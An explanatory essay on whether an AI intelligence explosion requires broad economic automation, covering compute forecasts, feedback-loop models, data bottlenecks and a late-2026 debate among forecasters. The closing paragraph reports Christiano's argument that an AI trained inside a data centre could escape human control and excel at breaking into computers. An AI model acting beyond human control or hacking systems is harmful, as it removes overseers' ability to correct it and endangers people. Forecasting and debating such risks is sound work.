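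These figures show where AI might create the most economic value, but not what AI progress requires. A few thousand researchers could be a negligible part of the economy and still determine how quickly AI improves. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not. Their conclusion also concerns economic growth rather than AI's abilities.

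Erdil and Barnett start from the premise that a shortage of compute for experiments may limit a software-driven acceleration. AI could help make more chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply that chain. This is the strongest reason to think that an intelligence explosion needs AI at work in much of the economy, but it depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute, which is still unresolved.

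Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to do most other jobs by the time it can fully automate research. They list 14 tasks of a medical scientist and judge that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Their argument is less convincing for AI research, which people do mostly on computers. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the coding at AI companies while still failing at many ordinary jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor.

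*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) suggests that AI could do all remote work once the computing power running AI systems exceeds that of all human brains. Erdil assumes that each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to 4 million brains at that rate. Matching all eight billion human brains would take 2,000 times as much computing power.

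That would take until about 2031 if computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's stock of AI chips. Erdil expected growth to slow, and in 2025 his median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years. A tenfold error in the brain figure would move the 2031 date by about two years at 3.3-fold annual growth.

Erdil also wrote that he didn't expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, that prediction already looks too cautious. But a doubling is far from an intelligence explosion, and he could still be right that a much larger acceleration will come only after such broad automation.

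### How AI could pay for its own chips

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how broad automation could feed back into AI progress. AI systems produce goods and services, the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips run and train more AI systems. Research in one field also helps research in others, as when better chips speed up work on algorithms.

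Ordinary investment doesn't cause runaway growth because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. AI changes this because investment can now increase the number of workers as well as machines. Growth becomes explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Cunningham and colleagues show how economic feedback could make up for a software loop that is too weak by itself. They add up the strength of three loops:

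- **Software.** More capable AI improves algorithms, which make AI more capable.
- **Training inputs.** More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data.
- **Research inputs.** The extra output also pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

Progress accelerates if the combined strength of the three loops is above 1. In the researchers' rough calculation for 2026, in which each point of AI capability made research 9 per cent more productive, the software loop had a strength of about 0.6. The other two loops would have to add a little over 0.4. Nobody knows whether they do, because working it out requires five further quantities, including how much AI raises output and how much extra data improves AI.

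"Output" in this model can mean the revenue of one company instead of a whole economy. If better models bring in more customers, the company can buy more chips without waiting for AI to transform farming or construction. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Anthropic's revenue and compute spending have both grown rapidly, for example, although some of the money for compute came from investors who expected future revenue, not from work that AI had already done.

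AI may need to do only a small share of the work across the economy. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary by Davidson and three co-authors, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. In another of their calculations, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

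The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so 5 per cent of their work is the work of about 175 million people, far more than the 7,700 researcher-equivalents that one company might need under the software-only model. But there may be enough chips for that many AI workers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the data centres being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

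The kind of work AI does also matters. In the same model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods and services. An explosion could therefore depend heavily on AI systems at chip designers and manufacturers, and much less on those in restaurants.

The 13 per cent and six-year figures are probably too optimistic because both calculations leave out bottlenecks. Tasks that only people can do could hold back everything else, however many AI systems handled the rest. Davidson and his co-authors find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, but they warn that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth.

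### Why are the economic loops slower?

Unlike better software, a larger supply of chips may require new factories, power stations and data centres. Clever AI systems can't help a country build these much faster unless robots or other machines also speed up the physical work.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself:

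| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough by itself |
| --- | --- |
| Better software | about 50% |
| Better chip technology | about 65% |
| More chip production | about 80% |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but they show why someone could doubt a software-driven explosion and still expect a slower one that involves much of the economy.

A stronger loop can still grow more slowly than a weaker one if each round takes longer. Suppose each round of software improvement is 1.2 times as large as the last and takes three months, while each round of chip production is twice as large as the last and takes three years. After three years, the software rounds are about nine times as large as at the start, and the chip rounds only twice as large. If good ideas for software then run out, the chip loop can keep going. A burst of software progress could also help the chip industry grow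 faster afterwards.

### Does AI need experience from real jobs?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that companies lack the data these systems would need to practise most valuable work. Companies may not be able to buy that data, even if they can buy more chips.

Programming is an exception because the internet contains enormous amounts of working code. For most other jobs, it mainly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. An AI system that could learn from a thousandth as many examples would still learn nothing about a task that had none.

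Simulations may not fill the gap. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. AI researchers confined to a data centre would find it even harder to judge their successor's skill at running a company or winning an election. Some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people respond to a product, because nobody knows in advance exactly what they will buy.

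This is an argument for putting AI to work in many kinds of jobs, though it doesn't show how many copies each job would need. A thousand copies in one office may learn fewer new things than ten copies in each of a hundred workplaces. The companies would also need their customers' permission to use the data.

A company wouldn't need data about every task if its AI researchers could invent a system that quickly mastered unfamiliar tasks on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that they could develop such a system without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

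### Patel's change of mind and the November debate

Patel previously argued that an intelligence explosion would need AI to be widely deployed. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he wrote that AI systems might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

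The speed-up at the leading companies was one reason, and recent progress in mathematics was another. AI systems had solved famous problems, though there was little sign that they could come up with important new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so they value a powerful new theory more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, so trying huge numbers of well-defined ideas can be valuable in itself.

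Patel also thinks AI systems are well suited to combining existing ideas from different fields. As an example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

In his replies to critics on 24 November, Patel disputes the claim that AI progress needs data from across the economy. He describes a study he did with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, work that doesn't require expertise in medicine or law.

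This reply is good for initial training, where companies already have vast amounts of text, but weaker for the later training that teaches a model to do a job, because filtering can't recover records that nobody made. Patel also argues more broadly that AI researchers can measure general learning ability directly, for example by how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Such games are also a partial answer to Reed because they are a cheap and varied source of unfamiliar problems, though a game's rules are much clearer than an office's.

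On 27 November Patel hosted a debate between Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expected weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerated.

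Erdil still thought the evidence for a software loop was too weak to justify high confidence, but his view had changed a lot. In April 2025 he gave about a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in compute. The two estimates don't describe exactly the same event, but the chance in the later one is at least as high, over a period less than a third as long. His median date for full automation was 2040.

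Erdil also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI could beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right about the games, Reed's argument will look weaker, but Erdil's own argument about chips will be largely unaffected.

### Fast progress in a narrow set of skills

Patel and Reed could both be partly right if AI research accelerated without AI becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help with other economically valuable work. Only the narrow ones are needed to sustain the software loop.

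Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each software improvement helps them. Suppose that each time software efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 20 per cent, but the next doubling adds 30 per cent less to broad capabilities than the one before. Broad capabilities then grow 16 per cent more slowly after each doubling (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), even though software efficiency is growing faster.

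Patel would reject the second assumption. The transformer was invented for translation but works for text and images in general, and reasoning methods developed on school mathematics and simple programs later helped in many other fields. These examples of narrow research with broad results don't show that every improvement spreads this way, and an AI workforce that optimises test scores might find many improvements that help only narrowly.

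Narrow skills may also fail to sustain the software loop. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages, each using half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for the second stage by a factor of 100 but can't improve the first, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with the basic design of models.

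Tests of AI systems on messy, real-world work are still rather odd. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending-machine businesses, agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI.

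An AI system could be dangerous or extremely useful without closing the whole gap. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. It might be poor at running a café and still be far better than people at research, planning and breaking into computers.
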